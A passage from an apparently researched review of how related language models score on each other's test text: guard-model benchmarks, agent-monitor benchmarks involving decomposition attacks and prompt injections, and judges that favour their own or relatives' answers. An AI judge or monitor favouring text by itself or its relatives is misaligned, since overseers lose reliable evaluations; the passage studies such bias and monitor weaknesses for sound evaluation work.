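| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 56.7% | 79.0% | 81.9% | +12.2 |
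| GPT-5-nano | No | 83.7% | 90.5% | 92.9% | +5.3 |
| Ministral 3B | Yes | 89.7% | 92.3% | 96.1% | +4.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 85.1% | 91.3% | 93.5% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 81.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% | +2.6 |
| WildGuard | Yes | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% | +2.1 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | Yes | 84.7% | 97.1% | 93.2% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 91.0% | 97.9% | 94.7% | −0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 88.9% | 98.0% | 92.3% | −1.9 |

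The synthetic prompts were easier than the others for 20 of the 24 supervisors, and the median gap was +2.8 points. The gaps for the four Mistral supervisors ranged from +1.2 to +4.9 and averaged +3.3, compared with an average of +3.1 for the other 20. The Mistral supervisors therefore had almost no extra advantage on the paraphrased data.

That comparison includes some weak supervisors, which have more room to improve. A fairer comparison uses only the 12 supervisors that detected between 87% and 93% of the non-synthetic prompts. In this group, the average gap is 3.3 points for the four Mistral supervisors and 2.2 points for the other eight. This difference of about one point is too small to mean much, since the uncertainty on a single supervisor's gap is between ±3 and ±6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano has the largest gap in the group.

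The result also depends on what the synthetic prompts are compared with. Ministral 3B's gap is +6.4 against the hand-written prompts alone, below the median of about +8.7 for all supervisors. Its gap is +3.8 against the prompts from existing datasets, where the median is about −2. Mistral Large 3 also does better on the synthetic prompts than on those from existing datasets, but WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral do worse.

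Both comparisons could mislead. Every supervisor found the team's hand-written prompts harder than those from existing datasets, so almost any other set of prompts would look easy beside them. The existing datasets are public, and some developers may have trained their supervisors on them, which would raise the rates on those datasets and make the synthetic prompts look hard. Neither comparison consistently suggests that the Mistral family does better.

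Ministral 3B had the highest detection rate of all 24 supervisors on the synthetic prompts, at 96.1%. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard 8B were next, both at 94.7%, so the lead is about five prompts. If the lead is not due to chance, it could come from a remaining fingerprint or from Ministral and the generator having similar criteria for harm, which paraphrasing would not remove.

Results for individual categories don't suggest that a fingerprint remains. A remaining fingerprint should help Ministral 3B most with harm to minors, where 70 of the 100 prompts are synthetic. Ministral 3B detected 96% of the prompts in that category, but 14 supervisors did better. Compared with the other supervisors, Ministral 3B did best on hate speech and self-harm, which have only 30 synthetic prompts each. However, most supervisors did so well on harm to minors that a small advantage would be hard to see.

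Waibl and colleagues reasonably conclude that the paraphrased data show no sign of a family-specific advantage at this resolution. The finding fits equally well whether paraphrasing removed an advantage or there never was one, and only the missing breakdown of the first run could show which happened.

### The model that filtered the prompts

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest synthetic gap. It is unrelated to the generator and wrote none of the prompts, but it did choose among them. Waibl and colleagues concede that Haiku may have favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. They had instructed it to reject vague or trivial candidates, and the prompts that were clear enough for Haiku to keep are probably also ones it can classify with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the second-largest gap, which is consistent with this explanation.

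Most of Haiku's 19.6-point gap comes from the hand-written prompts, of which it detected only 41.9%. Measured against the prompts from existing datasets, the gap shrinks to 8.2 points for Haiku and 2.9 for Sonnet. OpenAI's moderation model was not used to make the data, yet it has a gap of 9.9 points, or 3.8 against existing datasets. A supervisor can therefore have a large gap without any influence from the filter, especially if it does poorly on the hand-written prompts.

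The uneven mix of categories explains another part of the synthetic gap. Haiku detected 95% of the prompts about harm to minors but only 64.6% of all harmful prompts. Harm to minors makes up 18% of the synthetic prompts and 4% of the others. If Haiku's detection rate within each category were the same for every source, the mix alone would give it a synthetic gap of about four points overall and about three against the existing datasets. For Ministral 3B, the same calculation gives only 0.2 points overall, because its detection rate on harm to minors is much closer to its average.

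This leaves about five points of Haiku's advantage over existing datasets unexplained, give or take about six. The filter may have favoured Haiku, but the data are not enough to show that it did.

Any such effect probably worked through the content of the prompts, because Haiku selected them before another model reworded them. A filter and a generator could therefore inflate scores in different ways, and paraphrasing might correct only one of them. If the filter made the synthetic prompts easier for Claude models, it would also raise the average gap of the comparison group, the supervisors outside the Mistral family, and hide a small excess in the Mistral family. Without the two Claude models, that average falls from 3.1 points to 1.7.

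Another extreme value, the gap of −15.0 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, pulls that average the other way. But gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the input prompts, mostly because it refused to answer, and the team excluded those cases. If it refused synthetic prompts more often than other prompts, or refused the most obviously harmful ones, its gap would be a poor measure of how well it recognises harm. Leaving it out as well gives an average of 2.7 points. With only four Mistral supervisors, a reasonable choice about which supervisors to include can change the estimated excess by more than a point.

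### False alarms on the output test

If Ministral 3B associated the generator's style with harm, it should wrongly flag many of the benign responses in the output test, which the generator also wrote. It wrongly flagged 6.9% of them (about 21 of 300), compared with 1.7% (about five) of the corresponding benign requests, which people wrote.

Only Lakera Guard had a higher false-positive rate on the output test, at 14.0%, and its rate on the input test was even higher. Llama Guard 4's rate on the output test was 2.7%, and the remaining 20 supervisors were at or below 0.7%. Llama Guard 4 and X-Guard were the only other supervisors whose rates rose from the input test to the output test, both by less than one percentage point.

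Ministral 3B also had the highest detection rate on the output test, 96.1%. In the toy model from the previous section, its results correspond to harm scores about 0.3 higher for harmful items and 0.6 higher for benign ones than on the input test. This looks more like a general tendency to answer "harmful" than a better understanding of familiar text, because better understanding should have reduced false alarms.

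The generator's style is only one possible reason for this tendency. The other Mistral supervisors do not show it: Mistral Large 3 and WildGuard flagged none of the benign responses, and PolyGuard-Ministral flagged 0.3%. Responses also differ from requests in length and content, so a small general-purpose model may judge them less accurately. Waibl and colleagues treat the false alarms as a trade-off for high detection in a small, cheap model and do not connect them with the fingerprint.

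The paraphrasing makes the result harder to interpret. If it removed the generator's style from the responses, that style cannot have caused the false alarms. If the style remained, Ministral 3B's detection rate on the output test may still be inflated. The team has no human-written responses to compare with, and acknowledges that it did not measure whether paraphrasing worked as well on the output test as on the input test, but assumed it did. Benign responses from an unrelated generator would have shown whether Ministral 3B flags this generator's writing in particular or responses in general.

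The output test used longer texts, so it should also have been the better place to look for a fingerprint, but BELLS-O reports the change in score after paraphrasing for the input test only.

### Other explanations for the fall

A zero-shot supervisor would have to respond very strongly to style to lose 8.7 points when the fingerprint disappears, and the requests are only 5 to 25 words long. In the toy model, a drop of this size required a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is possible but a lot to attribute to the style of one sentence.

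Paraphrasing may also have changed what the prompts meant. In the published examples, some paraphrases state the harmful purpose more bluntly than the original, one states it less explicitly, and several add grammatical mistakes. Two team members approved every prompt in the input test as clearly harmful or clearly benign, but a prompt that is clear to a person can still confuse a small model.

The team answers that no other supervisor's score changed materially, which is evidence against a general effect of the paraphrasing. This is the best argument for the fingerprint explanation, because if paraphrasing had made the prompts much milder or less clear, some of the other supervisors should have missed more of them too. Still, different prompts are difficult for different supervisors, so a change in meaning or grammar could affect one model more than the rest.

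The released scores make this alternative less convincing. Ministral 3B detected the paraphrased prompts better than any other supervisor, so their clumsy wording does not seem to hurt its detection now. The wording could explain the original fall only if it interacted with whatever was different about the earlier setup.

Chance is another possible explanation for the fall, because the team investigated the supervisor that had come first. A top scorer has usually had some luck, and part of it disappears when the test changes. But if Ministral 3B had an independent 91% chance of detecting each synthetic prompt, its total would typically vary by only five or six detections, far less than the fall of about 33. Random variation in the replies probably wasn't the cause either, if the first run was as stable as the later ones, in which run-to-run variation made Ministral 3B's average detection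 rate uncertain by only 0.1 points.

The other Mistral supervisors are a more serious problem for the fingerprint explanation. If they took part in the first run, their scores did not fall with Ministral 3B's, so they did not noticeably benefit from the generator's style. All three have scores from the run six months before the released scores, but Waibl and colleagues do not list the supervisors in the first run.

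The explanation could still hold if how closely two models are related matters more than whether they belong to the same family. Of the four models, only Ministral 3B has a documented origin in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model, and the generator comes from the same line. WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral have had further training for safety detection, which may have made them less sensitive to style. This is plausible, but it narrows the claim from an advantage for related models to an advantage for one unusually close pair.

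BELLS-O relied on indirect evidence for the fingerprint: the change in score, the later comparison by source, and a small trial with commercial AI-text detectors, which look for machine-written text in general. It could have tested for the fingerprint directly by training a classifier to recognise the generator in the prompts before and after paraphrasing, or by comparing how well Ministral 3B and unrelated supervisors predicted both versions.

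An earlier version of the paper says that paraphrasing "strips latent generator fingerprints". In the later version, Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks can show whether paraphrasing removes the fingerprint or only weakens it.

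## Do models score higher on tests written by their relatives?

BELLS-O used only one generator for its synthetic requests, and we lack the figures needed to tell how much Ministral 3B gained from them. If models generally do better on text by their relatives, the same advantage should appear in other benchmarks. Only a few safety tests can be used to check this, and they show no clear family advantage. Models do score somewhat higher on questions they wrote themselves, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with style.

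### A benchmark that Gemma wrote and judged

The closest parallel is a test of monitors for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and web search). In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working for a user. Some contain a decomposition attack, in which the user splits a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. Others contain a prompt injection, in which a tool result such as an email includes a harmful instruction.

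Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote most of the text. For the decomposition attacks, the user's messages came from an existing dataset, and Gemma wrote the agent's replies and invented the tool results. For the prompt injections, Gemma continued recorded runs of other agents, mostly Claude models. Pramod and colleagues also used Gemma as a monitor. If a model is better than other models at judging text it wrote, Gemma should have outscored the other monitors.

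They gave the same instructions to nine other models. Each monitor rated how suspicious the agent's latest action was from 1 to 10, based on either that message alone or the whole conversation so far. A transcript's score was its highest rating. The table shows how well each monitor separated harmful transcripts from benign ones, measured by AUROC.

| Monitor | Decomposition, message alone | Decomposition, whole conversation | Injection, message alone | Injection, whole conversation |
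|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.910 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.992 |
| **Gemma 4 26B-A4B** | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.921 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.904 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 0.943 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.959 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.897 | 0.942 | 0.881 | 0.919 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.877 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
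| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.863 | 0.901 | 0.848 | 0.814 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a quarter of the transcripts) | – | 0.946 | – | 0.982 |

Gemma is a strong monitor but does not stand out, since Qwen3.6 27B scores higher in every column. Pramod and colleagues also tried 14 sets of instructions on both models, and Qwen had the higher AUROC in 21 of the 28 comparisons.

An advantage should be clearest in the first column, where the monitor sees only the agent's latest message, because in a decomposition attack Gemma wrote all of that text. But Gemma trailed Qwen3.6 by 0.018 there, compared with 0.011 when both saw the whole conversation.

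Gemma did even worse in a stricter comparison. Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful action and had Gemma end each copy with a refusal instead. The monitors had to tell the originals from the copies. When they judged single messages, Gemma had the lowest AUROC of the nine models tested, 0.789, while the others scored between 0.821 and 0.859. When they saw the whole conversation, Gemma came eighth out of ten.

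Gemma wrote both the harmful and the benign transcripts, so its style does not predict the label. This avoids the confounding of author and label in the BELLS-O input test. It also means the AUROC can't measure whether Gemma associates its own style with harm, because that association would raise the scores of both kinds of transcript. The benchmark is a better test of whether a model benefits from familiar text or from sharing the generator's ideas of harm.

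The test is still incomplete, because nobody knows how well Gemma would do on transcripts by another model. Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token (the "A4B" in its name), so its results might be surprisingly good for a model that uses so few. Pramod and colleagues concede that adding other monitors "cannot remove generator-side effects", since every monitor reads the same transcripts.

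They also checked for a different kind of leak. Gemma was given the user's harmful goal when it wrote the decomposition transcripts, so it might have left traces of that goal in the text, as in the BELLS-O story experiment. When Gemma rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without being given the goal, a monitor's AUROC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881, and the monitor flagged 40 transcripts instead of 42. However, 34 of the 40 first flags were on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions, so this check is only weak evidence about the effect of Gemma's wording.

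In a second check, which tested the wording more directly, Pramod and colleagues hid the user's stated intent in 50 harmful transcripts, and then also hid the agent's explanations of what it was doing. The detection rate rose from 70% to 72% and then to 84%, so the monitor evidently did not need Gemma's prose to detect the harm. The rise may be misleading, because the researchers set the threshold on benign transcripts with nothing hidden, and hiding text might make any transcript look more suspicious.

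### Detectors tested on several generators

When several models write the test texts, researchers can check whether each detector does best on text from models related to it. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. Six language models wrote 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups, and people labelled each text as hate speech or not. The eight detectors included OpenAI's Moderation and Google's Perspective.

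OpenAI's detector did best on text by GPT-3.5, as a family advantage would predict, but its F1 score was only 0.658 on text by GPT-4, another OpenAI model. Perspective, which comes from a different company, also scored lower on GPT-4's text (0.621) than on GPT-3.5's (0.878), so GPT-4's text was apparently harder for both detectors.

Shen and colleagues found that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and that the profanity caused false alarms. Hate speech made up about 31% of GPT-4's texts and 72% of GPT-3.5's, and such a difference can change a detector's F1 score even if it is equally good at classifying both sets. These differences could easily hide a small family advantage or look like one.

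*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with the same six models, using newer versions where OpenAI had updated them, and added three recent ones. This time GPT-4 wrote no hate speech, and neither did the newer OpenAI models GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Mistral-Instruct wrote the most, 1,253 texts.

As a result, 68% of the Mistral texts in the dataset are hate speech, but only 21% of the OpenAI texts are. A detector could improve its overall score by recognising which model wrote a text. Using more generators does not remove this confounding of author and label if some of them refuse to write the harmful items. Scoring each generator's texts separately avoids the problem, but it gives no detection rate for the three models that wrote no hate speech.

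The new labels are another possible source of bias. Becker and colleagues could not label all the texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini and compared its labels with human ones on 100 texts per generator. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on 36 of the texts by Meta's OPT, but on none of those by GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. This difference is not evidence of family favour, since texts from models that never write hate speech should be easy to label. But if OpenAI's detectors make the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, those mistakes will count as correct answers.

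*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a text was machine-written, a task where recognising their own style should help. The two generations of models tested averaged 51.1% and 60.6% accuracy on their own texts. They did slightly better on texts by other models of the same generation, at 51.9% and 62.3%. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GLM-5.1 were significantly worse on their own texts than on others'. If a model's own style doesn't help it detect machine-written text, a relative's style seems less likely to help it detect harmful text.

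### Separating the test writer from the grader

Research on ordinary benchmarks has gone further, because many developers now have a language model write the questions and grade the answers. Such a model can favour itself by writing questions that suit it or by grading its own answers generously.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated these biases by giving the model one job at a time. Their main task was translation. To measure the bias from writing the test, they had a model write the texts to be translated and an independent program, MetricX-QE, grade the translations. To measure the bias from grading, they had the model grade translations of texts that people had written. In a third condition, the model did both jobs.

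Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each created a benchmark, and all three translated every text. Xu and colleagues ranked the translations of each text, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks. Their measure is

self-bias = (a model's average rank on its own benchmark) − (its average rank on the other models' benchmarks).

A negative self-bias means the model does better on its own benchmark. In the condition where models both wrote and graded, Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. The average of the last two is 1.673, so Claude's self-bias was 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550, or about half a place. All three models came first on their own benchmarks.

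The measure assumes the other models' rankings are correct. If Gemini and GPT both underrated Claude, Claude would seem biased towards itself even if its own ranking were accurate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

These are the average self-biases for translation into English from languages such as Bemba, Aymara and Luo, which the models know less well:

| The model's job | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
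|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts gave each model an advantage of a quarter of a place or less. Grading had a larger effect, which the next section covers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because models showed more bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT showed less bias when they did both than when they only graded. The grading condition used different texts, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and the evidence for compounding is strong only for Claude.

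They propose that models favour their own texts because the models write poorly and repetitively in these languages. Ten or more repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times, but it translated the text into a normal English sentence without the repetition. Gemini kept the repetition in 90.4% of its translations of such Aymara texts, while GPT and Claude kept it in 94.2%.

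To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 of each model's 200 texts that most resembled its other texts with the 50 that least resembled them. The bias from writing was smaller in the less similar texts for every model. It went from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude.

A model can also gain by avoiding texts that are hard for it to translate. When Gemini had to supply its own translation with each Bemba text, the texts became much easier to translate, and the average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The advantage remained even when the models wrote only the texts.

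When the models wrote English texts to be translated into Bemba and Aymara, the bias from writing nearly vanished (0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT and −0.08 for Claude). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models writing varied English, which leaves few distinctive patterns. But they measured how varied the vocabulary was, and two models can be equally varied while preferring different words. Sun and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which model had written an English text, so distinctive patterns do exist. More likely, English fingerprints are strong but don't help a model translate.

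The researchers also had the models write and grade open-ended chat questions. In English, self-bias was near zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), but in Bemba it was −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude. GPT's self-bias was similar in both languages, at −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba. Its bias in English could have come from grading, because this experiment did not separate the effects of writing and grading.

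### Self-bias measured against human-written tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared models' results on generated tests with their results on human-written ones. Generated tests may be easier or harder, so they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Their definition is

self-bias = (relative accuracy on the model's own test) − (relative accuracy on a human-written test).

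Suppose a model answers 66% of its own questions correctly and the reference models average 60% on the same questions. Its relative accuracy is 66/60 = 1.10. On a human-written test, the model and the reference models all score 50%, so its relative accuracy is 1.00. Its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. The model scored 16 points higher on its own test than on the human-written one, but the reference models also scored 10 points higher, so most of the increase came from easier questions.

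Yuan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B. The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these figures correspond to about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

They then isolated three possible sources by changing only part of a test at a time:

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
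|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The tested model reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the tested model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The tested model wrote the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Style was the smallest source in both subjects. The three values add up to more than the total self-bias, so they overlap, and the split is approximate. The value for the choice of questions also depends on o3-mini, which stood in for human writers and is related to two of the tested models.

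Wrong answers have such a large effect because a model that makes a mistake when it writes the key often makes the same mistake when it takes the test. Yuan and colleagues prove that models must, on average, agree at least as well with their own keys as with each other's. For two models that give answer y with probabilities p(y) and q(y), the average advantage of using their own keys is

½ × Σ (p(y) − q(y))².

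This difference can't be negative. For example, suppose one model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the other answers A 40% of the time and B 60%. They match their own keys 68% and 52% of the time, an average of 60%. They match each other's keys 44% of the time. The difference is 0.16, as the formula predicts. The formula applies whether A or B is correct, so some of this apparent accuracy is only each model's consistency with itself.

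Some models did worse on most generated tests than their scores on the human-written test would suggest. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the human-written questions in training. This contamination would inflate the models' scores on the human-written test and make every generated test look unfavourable to them. It would also raise the reference average on the human-written test, so uncontaminated models would seem to gain from generated tests.

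The results of a statistical check called ConStat support this explanation but add little independent evidence for it. ConStat flags a model that scores much higher on the human-written test than its results on generated tests predict, which is nearly the same pattern the researchers were trying to explain. It flagged QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in both subjects, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding.

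### From answering questions to detecting harm

A model that recognises who wrote a question still has to work out the answer, because the author's style doesn't reveal it. But in a harm test, style can reveal the correct label if every item the generator wrote is harmful. Question-answering experiments therefore can't measure how much a supervisor would gain from associating an author with harm.

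They are more useful for the explanation that models read familiar text better. Yuan and colleagues had a model reword human-written questions in its own style, keeping the subject and the correct answers the same. The gain was about one percentage point in mathematics and less than half a point in language understanding, again assuming a reference average of 60%. A relative should usually gain less than the model, because it shares only part of the style.

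A model tends to ask about subjects it knows, which biases its choice of questions. This bias was also small in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The corresponding bias for a supervisor model comes from sharing the generator's ideas of harm. It could be larger, because what counts as harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

The bias from wrong answers applies only if the generator or a relative decides the labels. It can't explain the BELLS-O result on user requests, because two people approved every prompt. It could matter more in the Gemma benchmark, where the generator's instructions determined which transcripts counted as harmful. Claude Opus 5 later found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition transcripts labelled harmful.

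Contamination could also hide a family advantage in BELLS-O, if some supervisors had trained on the public datasets that supplied part of its prompts.

Most of these experiments also tested models on their own text rather than on text by relatives. The three models in Xu and colleagues' study come from different companies. The seven in Yuan and colleagues' study include two versions of GPT-4o and three models from the Qwen line or built on it. Each model took the tests written by all the others. Averaging the results within and between these families would answer the question more directly, but Yuan and colleagues don't report those averages.

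When Waibl and colleagues had the synthetic requests paraphrased, Ministral 3B's score on them apparently fell by about nine points. That is several times the style effect that Yuan and colleagues found when models reworded questions themselves. If a fingerprint caused the fall, familiar wording alone is probably too weak to explain it. A learned association between Mistral's style and harm could have a larger effect.

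## Do model judges favour text written by their relatives?

Many developers use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of others, usually by showing it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Like a supervisor, a judge reads a text and gives a verdict, and researchers have studied the effect of relatedness much more closely in judges. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, models favoured themselves more when they graded than when they wrote the test.

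### Preference leakage

A judge may favour a model because that model learned from the judge or one of its relatives. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. Both students were base models, so they should have had little of any other assistant's style.

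The copies of each student then answered 1,305 questions from two public collections, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA compared the answers in pairs. For each student in a pair, Li and colleagues calculated

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average covers the two teachers of the students being compared. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses.

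Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answer to Gemini's student's answer 60% of the time, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student's answer 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rate exceeds the average by (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student also wins 60% of the time when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o does, so the score for the pair is +20%. If both judges gave the same win rates, the score would be zero.

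| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, the highest score would mean a win rate of about 64% from the related judge and 36% from the other. The near-zero scores in the last row could mean that GPT-4o and LLaMA are impartial, or that they have similar preferences. If their preferences are similar, each would rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and the score would miss any bias they share. The score also includes no outside measure of quality, so it can show that each judge favours its own student more than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong.

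Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation of the data's author to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers, and wrote its own on new prompts | 22.3% |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers, and wrote its own on the same prompts | 19.3% |
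| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o's student, for example) | 2.8% |

Judges favoured models that had learned from them almost as much as they favoured themselves, but favoured models from the same family much less. Part of the drop in the last row may be because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges. If they choose more erratically, the win rates they produce move towards 50% and the score shrinks. No row quite fits Ministral 3B and the BELLS-O generator, which are related but did not learn from each other.

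The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the judge. Li and colleagues replaced some of the 30,000 examples with text by humans or other models, and found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of their answers in its prompt. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

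The judges could not recognise their own students' text, even though they favoured it. When asked whether a single answer came from their own student, they were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time, where chance is 50%, and they did no better with pairs. A trained classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. A model's verdicts can therefore depend on traces of an author even when the model cannot identify that author. The BELLS-O explanation works only if this is true of Ministral 3B.

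Some of those traces are stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for LLaMA and Gemini. Preference leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Family names are only a rough guide to how similar two models are, especially when developers keep their training data secret. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead measures similarity from behaviour, using CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

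CAPA starts with observed agreement, the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option).

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them. CAPA therefore calculates how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, this chance agreement is

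c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

The last step expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies, and a value of 1 means they always agree. If two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options, their chance agreement is 0.813. If they agree on 90% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.087/0.187 = 0.46. For two models that are each 50% accurate, chance agreement is only 0.333, so the same 90% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.85. The second pair is more alike because both models must choose the same wrong option on at least 40% of the questions.

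Goel and colleagues compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Every model answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model and how accurate each model really was. The judges read the free answers and decided whether each was correct, without an answer key.

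Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5 7B but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

A capable judge will resemble accurate models more than inaccurate ones, and accurate models deserve higher scores, so a judge's scores could correlate with similarity even without favouritism. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated the partial correlation between each judge's scores and its similarity to the models it judged, controlling for the models' accuracy. The correlation fell but remained significant for all nine judges. It ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, and was 0.60 for Ministral 8B.

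This result may have nothing to do with style. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and CAPA measures how often two models make the same mistakes. Similarly, a supervisor that shares the generator's ideas of harm has an advantage that even a perfect paraphrase of the text would not remove. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so even strong supervisors from different companies may increasingly make the same mistakes.

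### Is the preferred text simply better?

A judge should prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where researchers can check which answer is right. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama models preferred their own answer on a mathematics test, that answer was correct about 97% and 95% of the time, respectively.

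Most of this self-preference was therefore justified. But when Qwen2.5 72B had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both results can be true because such cases are rare for a strong model.

Even that 86% may not be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is poorly equipped to judge other answers to it, and might accept another model's wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer as self-preference.

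Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, 0.3 points more than it gave the substitutes. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries 49.2%, 17.8 points less than it gave the substitutes. More of the bias remained in some large models. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers in mathematics 54.1%, 20.0 points more than it gave the substitutes.

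This is the most serious objection to the literature on self-preference, but it is less informative about preference for relatives. If some of the substitute answers came from the judge's own family, subtracting the baseline would remove any family preference along with the judge's general errors.

The same objection applies to another result from Li and colleagues. They took pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. Without an unrelated judge for comparison, we can't tell whether the same answers would have misled an unrelated model too.

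On open-ended tasks, researchers need some other standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people. Three annotators rated each of 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same nine models rated them too. The analysis fits

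judge's rating = judge's leniency + b × human rating + self-bias + family bias + error,

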